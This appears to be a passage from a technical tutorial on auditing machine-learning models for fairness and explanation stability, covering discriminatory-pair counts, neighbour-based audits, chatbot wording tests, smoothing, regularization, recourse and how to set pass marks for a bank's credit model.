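If a search finds 10,000 discriminatory pairs, that doesn't mean the model discriminates against 10,000 people, or against any particular share of applicants. The count depends heavily on the search method, as the fifteenfold difference between MAFT and Aequitas on the same models shows. It also includes many near-copies. A record with ten features that can each go up or down by one step has $3^{10} - 1 = 59{,}048$ close variants. If the record is a hit, half of its variants might be hits too, even though they all describe roughly the same applicant.

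Most possible records also never occur. One dataset that Du and Chen used allows about $4 \times 10^{15}$ combinations of values, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Themis reports the share of possible inputs for which the decision changes, which Galhotra and colleagues distinguish from discrimination among the people the software is used on. Their finding that a system designed to be fair discriminated against up to 98% of an input subdomain refers to combinations of values, not people. *Latent Imitator* (2023) describes a search for discriminatory records that are more likely to occur in the population. This makes the records it finds more relevant, but counting them still doesn't give a rate of discrimination.

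The auditor can estimate how often the protected attribute affects decisions by changing it in a random sample of real records. If this changes 30 of 1,000 decisions, the rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 4%. The rate can understate the problem. In the bank example, every woman loses 0.04 points, but the rate includes only those close enough to the cutoff for the decision to change. The auditor should therefore also report the average change in score.

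A search can still find faults that a sample would miss, such as discrimination against a kind of applicant the bank has rarely had. But neither approach can prove that a model is fair. If no decision changes in a sample of 1,000, the true rate of changed decisions could still be about 0.3%. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that no method based on sampling can guarantee Dwork's condition for every pair of people, even if the condition is relaxed to allow a small violation $\tau$.

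### Comparing people with their nearest neighbors

Another kind of test invents no records. It compares each person's prediction with those for the $k$ most similar people in the data. Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, examines how small changes to the data affect this kind of audit. If $N_k(i)$ contains the nearest neighbors of person $i$, a common score is

$$A_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \big(1 - |f(x_i) - f(x_j)|\big)$$

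which is 1 if all the neighbors get the same prediction as person $i$. A small change in the features can replace some of the neighbors and so change the score, even if every prediction stays the same.

Maity proves that the neighbors cannot change if the gap $\gamma_i$ between the farthest neighbor and the nearest person outside the group is large enough. If every record moves by at most $\epsilon$, the distance between any two records changes by at most $2\epsilon$. The farthest neighbor can therefore move up to $2\epsilon$ further away while an outsider comes up to $2\epsilon$ closer, so the neighbors stay the same if $\gamma_i > 4\epsilon$. For example, if an applicant's tenth neighbor is 0.50 away and the eleventh person is 0.58 away, the ten neighbors stay the same if every record moves by less than 0.02.

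Maity measures instability by audit volatility, the average change in the score over all $n$ people and over random perturbations of the data from $X$ to $X'$:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{E}\,\big|A_i(X) - A_i(X')\big|$$

The experiments used a logistic regression, ten neighbors and 30 random perturbations of each dataset. These are the results for the largest perturbations, with $\epsilon = 0.2$ after standardizing the continuous features:

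| Data | Groups of neighbors that stayed the same | Average number of neighbors replaced (out of 10) | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 76.5% | 0.26 | 0.0024 |
| Bank marketing | 70.5% | 0.32 | 0.0015 |
| COMPAS | 51.5% | 1.10 | 0.0043 |

Almost half the groups of neighbors changed in COMPAS, yet the average score moved by less than half a percentage point, because the new neighbors usually had similar predictions to the old ones. These audits were quite stable on average, although a few people's scores could have changed more. If the audit uses yes-or-no decisions, replacing one neighbor can change a person's score by 0.1. A volatility of 0.0043 could then mean that about 4% of people's scores changed by that much each time.

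The perturbations were also random, so a worst-case search would probably find larger changes. Because Maity holds the predictions fixed, volatility doesn't include any instability in the model. An auditor who wants to know the full effect of data errors would also need to recompute the predictions.

Replacing the mean of the ten comparisons with the median gave lower volatility than replacing it with the worst one. But the median doesn't change when only a minority of neighbors get a different decision, so if three of ten similar applicants do, the score is still a perfect 1.

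### Text classifiers

An auditor can change "he" to "she" in a text and compare the model's predictions, but the result may also depend on the rest of the wording. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness*, test changes to the pronoun and to the other wording together. Their standard, robust individual fairness, requires a model to give the correct answer for both versions of a text, even when synonyms replace other words.

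They tested four older language models, including BERT, on tasks such as identifying a person's profession from a biography. Their search replaces words with synonyms separately in the male and female versions of a text, so "talk" might become "discuss" in his biography and "chat" in hers. The search made the model right about one version and wrong about the other in 18.0% or 19.5% of pairs, depending on which version it targeted. When both versions had to use the same synonyms, the figures fell to 7.9% and 6.5%.

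Li and colleagues take this as a reason to choose synonyms separately for the two texts. But the texts then differ in more than gender, so some of the extra failures may be unrelated to gender. They could check this by using different synonyms in two copies of the same biography without changing the gender. The lower figures are better evidence of gender bias.

The synonyms must also preserve the meaning. Li and colleagues accept a replacement only if another language model judges that each expression implies the other. A filter based on how close words are in an embedding would allow "China" to become "Guangzhou". On Adult records rewritten as text, 51% of pairs withstood the search with this weaker filter, compared with 69% with the stricter one.

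Rewording changes a fairness score only if it affects the groups differently. In an example from *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025), replacing "work" with "craftsmanship" changed a model's probabilities by around 10%, but the effect was similar for both groups, so the fairness score hardly changed.

### Chatbots and the wording of the question

An auditor testing a chatbot needs a way to compare two free-text answers. Srinivasan and Abdel (2025), in *GenFair*, generated prompts about people with combinations of ethnicity, age, income and other characteristics, then changed some of these characteristics and checked whether the tone of the answer changed. They counted a fault in 73% of pairs for GPT-4 and 69% for Llama 3, compared with 54% and 51% for prompts made from simple templates.

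These figures are not rates of discrimination. One of Srinivasan and Abdel's examples asks for career advice first for a young female beginner and then for a young male senior engineer, and a good adviser would answer those differently. In another, they change a nurse who "is recognized" for excellent care into one who "is not recognized", and still expect the same tone. They also collected only one answer per prompt, so nobody can tell how many of the faults are variation between runs of the same prompt. The paper gives the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, as 0.7 in one place and 0 in another.

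*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested whether rewording a question changed a model's answer. It asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with each of 200 statements expressing stereotypes. Each question was worded five ways with the same meaning, and the temperature was zero. In 17.1% of the 1,600 pairs of model and statement, the answer changed with the wording.

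Some of this was variation between repeat runs. On a smaller set of 320 combinations, using three different wordings produced a change in 10.5% of cases, while asking the same question three times produced a change in 6.3%. The difference is about 4 points (95% interval 1.0 to 7.5), so wording had a real effect, but more than half of the changes would have occurred without any rewording.

A model's overall bias score still varied by 5 to 14 points across the five wordings. The ranking of the models was mostly stable, but one wording reversed 14% of the pairwise comparisons. The ranking changed more when Gan and colleagues turned the same statements into four kinds of test, such as choosing between two sentences, with 9 of the 28 pairs of models changing order at least once.

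The direction of a bias may be more consistent than its size. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) describes a test of six models on moral dilemmas with three new wordings. In 16 of the 18 combinations of model and wording, revealing a person's gender or race turned decisions against that person more often than in their favor, although the size of the difference varied.

Rewording can also change whether a model answers. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), researchers asked GPT-6 Luna to rate the intelligence of people living at given coordinates. The model refused 10% of the time with the original wording and 61% of the time with the scale reversed. A bias score that leaves out refusals would cover very different sets of places under the two wordings, so the auditor should report the refusal rate for each.

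A test can use many wordings without collecting more answers. Gan and colleagues calculated the typical error of a score based on 200 answers, compared with the average over 360 prompt templates. The templates varied the task, the role given to the model and the tone as well as the wording. The typical error was 10.6 points when all 200 answers came from one template, and 1.9 points when the researchers drew them at random from all the templates and statements.

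## Deciding what to do when a test fails

A stability test produces numbers, so the tester has to decide which values count as a pass. The tester should do this before seeing the results, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards.

### Setting the pass mark

Suppose a bank tells each refused applicant the main reason for the refusal. A change in the attribution matters to the applicant if it changes that reason, so the bank could require that typing errors change the reason for at most 5% of applicants. To check this, the bank can introduce one random typing error into the data of each of 93 randomly chosen applicants. If the reason changes for at most one of them, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%.

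The pass mark must also allow for repeat-run variation. If two runs on the same record give different main reasons 8% of the time, the method will exceed a 5% limit before anyone has altered the data. The bank has to deal with this sampling noise before it tests input changes.

A natural test for a fairness metric is whether small input changes move it across the limit that decides if the system is acceptable. If the law or a contract allows a gap of 10 points, a change from 2 to 6 points doesn't affect compliance, but a change from 9.8 to 10.2 does.

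*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines refusal notices produced by a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed. It gives three kinds of grounds for choosing a measure of faithfulness: the form of the explanation, the rules on what it must disclose, and the purpose of disclosing it. These are also good grounds for choosing a pass mark. If a notice lists four reasons, the bank should compare the top four. If the notice is meant to help people reapply, replacing "income" with "loan-to-income ratio" matters less than replacing it with "length of employment".

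In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) score an explanation by its average rank correlation with the explanations of about 100 slightly altered records. They recommend a pass mark of 0.80, which worked well on most of their eight datasets. To adjust it, they plot the share of records that pass at each possible mark and look for the first bend in the curve. Neither the default mark nor this adjustment takes account of the consequences for the user. Swapping only the top two features leaves the rank correlation at 0.80 or above for any model with four or more features. A bank's explanations could therefore pass even if a typing error changed the main reason given to every applicant.

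Another, more useful part of their method predicts each record's score from the scores of its nearest neighbors, usually seven. If a record passes but its predicted score is below the passing mark, they call it uncertain and recommend that a person examine it.

Regulators give little guidance on what numerical limit to use. *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, lists instability among the weaknesses of explanation techniques. But it describes the global requirements for managing model risk as mostly high-level, and only a few national financial authorities have issued specific guidance. Some countries or industries may still set a numerical limit, so a bank has to check the rules that apply to it.

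### Sampling noise and unsuitable settings

Once the tester has found the cause of the instability, the remedy is often clear. If the cause is sampling noise, the remedy is to take more samples. For example, if the true scores of two reasons differ by 0.02 and each measured score has a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs, a single run puts them in the wrong order about 24% of the time. Averaging 16 independent runs reduces this to 0.2%.

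Fixing the random seed makes every run agree but doesn't solve the problem, because the main reason given to the applicant still depends on which seed the programmer happened to choose. If two reasons remain nearly tied after many runs, the bank should report both.

A poorly chosen baseline should be replaced with one that fits the question. The way SHAP fills in missing features also has to fit the question. Sarpong and Commey point out that filling them in with values from everyone and with values from similar people gives the same answer only when the features are independent. Switching from one method to the other may make the attributions steadier, but it also changes what they mean. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such assumptions.

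LIME can become unstable because many of its random variants describe impossible people. The tester can make it sample only records that obey the logical constraints. Vascotto and colleagues generate realistic records for their stability test in a way that could also work inside LIME:

1. Group the validation data into clusters of about ten records, and pick a central record to represent each cluster.
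2. Find the cluster that the applicant belongs to, and choose one of the five nearest other clusters at random.
3. Move the applicant's numerical features about 5% of the way towards that cluster's central record.
4. Give each categorical feature a 5% chance of taking the central record's value.

Inputs interpolated between two records resemble real data more closely than random noise does, but they can still break exact rules. For example, if one applicant has an income of 40,000, another has 80,000, and both ask for 10,000, their averaged loan-to-income ratio is 0.1875, but the correct ratio for their average income of 60,000 is 0.1667. The software still has to recompute such columns.

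### Smoothing and its cost

If the model itself is sharply curved, the tester can smooth the explanation or change the model. Smoothing is easier because it leaves the bank's decisions alone. The table shows the effect of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, on the earlier example, $f(a, b) = \max(2a, 3b)$:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Change in attribution from (1.50, 1.01) to (1.52, 1.00) | Attribution at (1.60, 0.90) |
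|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 3.61 | (2, 0) |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | (1.99, 0.01) |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | (1.22, 1.17) |

At (1.60, 0.90), $b$ would have to rise by 0.17 before it affected the output. A little smoothing removes most of the instability near the corner and hardly changes the attribution at this point. Heavy smoothing reduces the instability further, but it gives $b$ almost as large an attribution as $a$.

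Smoothing distorts an explanation because a smoothed gradient is the exact gradient of a different function, which averages the model's output over the noise. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call this distortion an "explanation gap" and measure it for several methods. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, varied the training data instead of the input and also found that stronger smoothing made maps steadier but less faithful.

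In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that the stability of explanations depends on the stability of the model, so a stable model gives stable explanations without smoothing. Smoothing always makes an unstable model's explanations more stable, but it may also make them less faithful. Tan and Tian prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and support their theory with experiments on six explanation methods.

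Yeh and colleagues seem to disagree, since they found that moderate smoothing usually improved stability and faithfulness together. The two results are compatible because faithfulness depends on the size of the change that the explanation is supposed to predict. Yeh and colleagues measure it by infidelity, the squared error when the attribution predicts the effect of a change $I$. If $I$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ in every feature, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is

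$$\phi^* = \mathrm{E}_J\big[\nabla f(x + J)\big]$$

where $J$ has the same distribution as $I$. This is exactly SmoothGrad with noise of size $s$. In the example, smoothing improves faithfulness until the noise is as large as the changes of interest, then makes it worse. The tester should therefore choose the noise level from the changes that the explanation must describe, instead of raising it until the stability test passes.

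### Changing the model

A simpler model may be the best answer when the bank has no good reason to treat nearly identical applicants differently. A linear model, for example, has the same gradient everywhere. Regularization, which penalizes complexity during training, is a less drastic change than replacing the model. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a limit on how much the gradient of a ReLU network can change between two inputs. The limit depends only on the size of the weights and the number of kinks between the inputs, so penalizing large weights lowers it.

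In *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) criticize most training methods for limiting the overall distance between attributions when users look at the top few features. Their method trains the model to keep those features at the top, which suits a bank that reports only the main reasons for a decision.

Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, offer a guarantee. Instead of searching for a damaging change, their software works out a range that must contain every possible gradient:

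1. Replace each feature of the record with an interval, such as income plus or minus 50.
2. Pass the lowest and highest values through the network to find the range of each unit's output.
3. Pass these ranges backwards through the gradient calculation to find the lowest and highest possible gradient for each feature.
4. Check whether even the worst gradient in that range is acceptable.

For $\max(2a, 3b)$ at (1.50, 1.01), if each feature can vary by up to 0.005, $2a - 3b$ lies between −0.055 and −0.005, so $3b$ is always larger and the gradient must be (0, 3). If each feature can vary by up to 0.01, $2a - 3b$ can be positive or negative, so the gradient for $a$ could be anywhere from 0 to 2 and the guarantee fails.

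The calculation takes only about as long as four ordinary predictions, but its ranges are often wider than necessary. A failed guarantee therefore doesn't prove that a damaging change exists. To get more guarantees, Wicker and colleagues add the total width of the ranges to the quantity that training minimizes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \alpha \sum_i \big(\text{upper}_i - \text{lower}_i\big)$$

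where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual prediction error and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The second term is zero when the gradient is constant around a record, so this training pushes the network towards a model that is linear near each training record. In the extreme, it becomes linear everywhere.

Their training method was the only one that produced guarantees on all six datasets they tested. On census and credit data, they counted an attack as successful if it pushed a sensitive feature such as gender into the top five, and their training prevented this with no loss of accuracy. But accuracy did fall on images, by 5% for skin conditions and 3% for pneumonia. On handwritten digits, it fell by 2% for every 0.01 added to the interval used in training.

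Wicker and colleagues' training method also made some explanations more informative. They deliberately biased the training labels in favor of one group, then measured how much of the gradient fell on the sensitive feature. The gradients revealed the bias much more readily in models trained with their method than in the others. This fits Tan and Tian's result that explanations can become more stable without becoming less faithful when the stability comes from the model. But a retrained model makes different decisions, so the bank has to repeat its accuracy and fairness tests.

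### Averaging methods and reweighting gradients

Averaging several explanation methods can give less stable explanations than using the most stable method alone. Vascotto and colleagues combined integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. On census data, the combination was more stable than the least stable of the three methods but less stable than the most stable one.

Positive and negative scores can also cancel when averaged. If three methods give a feature 0.2, 0.2 and −0.4, the mean is zero even though the feature is important according to all three. Vascotto and colleagues therefore rank the features by absolute size within each method and average the ranks, with a penalty when the signs differ. This prevents cancellation but discards whether a feature counted for or against the applicant, which a bank needs to know.

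Entropy-regularized integrated gradients, the 2026 method from Myana and colleagues, instead changes how one method divides the credit. At each step from the baseline to the input, the output changes by some amount, and the method gives feature $i$ the share

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2 / T)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2 / T)}$$

where $g_i$ is the feature's gradient at that step. The temperature $T$ controls how evenly the method spreads the credit. At a high temperature, a sudden jump in one gradient has little effect because all the shares are nearly equal.

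Myana and colleagues report that, across eleven networks, stability was about 47 times better than with the next-best method, and the maps located objects about 24% better. Faithfulness, measured by hiding or revealing the top-ranked pixels, was about the same as for the best alternatives. The best temperature was around 3.

The improvement in stability is smaller than it looks. Max-sensitivity, one of the three measures used to show it, is an absolute distance, so it falls when spreading credit evenly over thousands of pixels makes the whole attribution small. On the six ImageNet networks with published figures, max-sensitivity was 31 to 200 times better than with the next-best method. On the measure that adjusts for the size of the attribution, the advantage was 1.4 to 12.7 times, averaging about 7. That is still a large gain, but Myana and colleagues warn that better stability does not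 guarantee faithfulness.

The method is also unsuitable for giving reasons for a loan refusal, because the shares it assigns can't be negative. The earlier applicant earns 40,000, owes 10,000 and scores 0.2. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns 0.40 to income and −0.20 to debt. With a temperature of 3, the entropy-regularized version assigns 0.10 to each, which wrongly implies that debt raised the applicant's score.

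### When good advice has to jump

People can also use an attribution as advice on how to get a better decision, which researchers call recourse. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that such advice sometimes has to be unstable.

Suppose a person can change their features by a distance of at most $r$ and wants some improvement in the model's output. An attribution offers recourse if it points towards a reachable input that gives this improvement. It can point in any direction that works, or be anything at all if none does. Fokkema and colleagues prove that for any reasonable measure of improvement, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can both be continuous (free of sudden jumps) and always offer recourse.

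Their proof idea uses a single feature and the model $f(x) = x^2$. Let the person want to raise the output by at least 1, and let $r$ be 1.5:

1. Below −0.42, only moving left works, so the attribution must be negative.
2. Above 0.42, only moving right works, so the attribution must be positive.
3. Between these points, both directions work, so the attribution must not be zero.
4. A continuous attribution can't go from negative to positive without passing through zero, so it must fail somewhere in between.

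SmoothGrad gives $2x$ here, which is smooth. But it is zero at $x = 0$, where someone could improve their result by moving either way. Fokkema and colleagues describe a similar problem with a system that accepts profile photographs only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. If the two are equally bright, making the background either lighter or darker would help, but the gradient is zero for every pixel.

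The theorem doesn't apply when the accepted inputs form a convex region, as they do for a linear classifier, and people can change any feature. In that case, the smallest change that would get an applicant accepted varies smoothly from one applicant to the next. But Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict in most other models, including decision trees and neural networks. They argue that recourse should take priority when it is the purpose of the explanation.

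A bank can often avoid abrupt changes in its advice by listing every option. Suppose it accepts couples when $\max(2a, 3b)$ is at least 3.2. At (1.50, 1.01), the smallest sufficient change is to raise $b$ by 0.06, while at (1.53, 0.99) it is to raise $a$ by 0.07. If the bank lists only the smallest sufficient change, the advice switches from one partner to the other. If it lists both options, the advice changes only from "raise $a$ by 0.10 or $b$ by 0.06" to "raise $a$ by 0.07 or $b$ by 0.08".

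### Attributions that should change

An explanation method that gives the same attribution for every input passes every stability test, so a tester also needs a test that such a method fails. Manna and Sett (2024) propose one in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*. They make small changes to a text until the model's prediction changes, then check whether the attribution has changed too. The changes include synonyms, misspellings and different names or places. They measure the change in attribution with a distance that is 0 if the words keep the same order of importance, 0.5 if the two orders are unrelated and 1 if the order reverses.

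When synonyms changed the predictions of the language model BERT on film reviews, the average distance was 0.74 for LIME and 0.71 for SHAP, but only 0.17 for plain gradients. Manna and Sett conclude that gradients are not sensitive enough.

Part of the difference may come from the signs of the attributions. The film reviews have only two classes, so a word that counts for one class counts against the other. If each attribution is for whichever class the model predicted, a changed prediction will reverse the order of the words even if the model weighs every word as before. Consistent with this, the distances for LIME and SHAP were lower (0.64 and 0.62) on news articles, which had four classes. Explaining the same class before and after the input change would avoid the problem.

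A faithful explanation can fail Manna and Sett's test, although they call passing it a necessary condition for faithfulness. For example, a linear model's gradient is correctly the same on both sides of the cutoff. The test works better for methods that satisfy completeness, because their contributions have to add up to the new score. Such a method has failed if the score changes a lot while the attribution stays the same.

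### When to switch explanation methods

Some researchers see stability as evidence of faithfulness. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help uncover explanations that reflect the model's real reasoning, although it accepts that the link depends on how one measures faithfulness. The argument has some force when a method also passes other checks, but stability alone is weak evidence because heavily smoothed attributions and constant attributions are very stable too.

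Instability is therefore a reason to investigate a method, but not enough reason to replace it. Switching makes sense if the method caused the instability and the replacement can be used to answer the same question at least as faithfully. The replacement must also pass the test on records that weren't used to choose it, because a method can pass by luck. Suppose six methods each change the main reason for exactly 5% of applicants. Each has about a 5% chance of passing the test on 93 applicants, so if their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about one in four.

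Testing on data with a known answer can reveal whether a replacement explanation tool is unfaithful. In their O'Reilly post, Hall and colleagues describe training an XGBoost model on artificial data whose outcome depended on only four features. Three explanation tools all ranked those four highest overall. For one record, however, all three also gave weight to a feature that had no effect on the outcome, so switching between them would not have helped. Hall and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a false pattern, since three different tools were unlikely to make the same mistake.

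People can also build models whose explanations look innocent, so passing these tests does not prove that a model is honest.

### When a fairness metric is unstable

Replacing an unstable fairness metric with a steadier one is usually a mistake. Demographic parity, for example, is unaffected by wrong labels only because it doesn't account for who was qualified, so it can't show whether qualified people have an equal chance of approval. An auditor who needs to know that should keep the equal opportunity difference and report its uncertainty.

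For the bank's gap of 5 points, the auditor should report both the sampling interval (−9.5 to 19.5) and the range for up to two wrong labels in group B (1.1 to 8.6), because they cover different kinds of error. The bank should not describe this result as a pass, because the sampling interval extends above the 10-point limit.

More data will help most if it comes from the smaller group. Adding 70 qualified people to group B, which has 40, would reduce the standard error from 7.4 to 5.0 points. Adding them to group A, which has 200, would reduce it only to 7.3 points. If the gap stayed at 5 points, the bank would need about 540 qualified people in each group before the whole interval fell below 10 points.

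The added records have to come from new people, because copying existing records makes the interval narrower without adding any information. Merging small groups also narrows the interval, but the merged figure can hide a problem that affects only one of them.

### From finding to action

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs on the same record give different reasons | Draw more samples, then repeat the test |
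| Two reasons remain nearly tied | Report both |
| The attribution depends on an arbitrary baseline or on impossible records | Choose a baseline that fits the question, sample only valid records and report the settings |
| The model is sharply curved, but its decisions are justified | Keep the explanation, or smooth it over a stated size of change and check its faithfulness |
| The model treats nearly identical people differently for no good reason | Regularize or simplify the model, then repeat the accuracy and fairness tests |
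| Advice jumps between two options that both work | List both options |
| The attribution stays the same when the score changes a lot | Reject a method that should satisfy completeness, however stable it is |
| Another method is more stable | Switch only if it answers the same question, is at least as faithful and passes on new records |
| The interval for a fairness metric includes the limit | Report the result as inconclusive and collect more records, starting with the smallest group |
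| A few wrong labels could change the fairness verdict | Report the worst-case range and check a sample of the labels |
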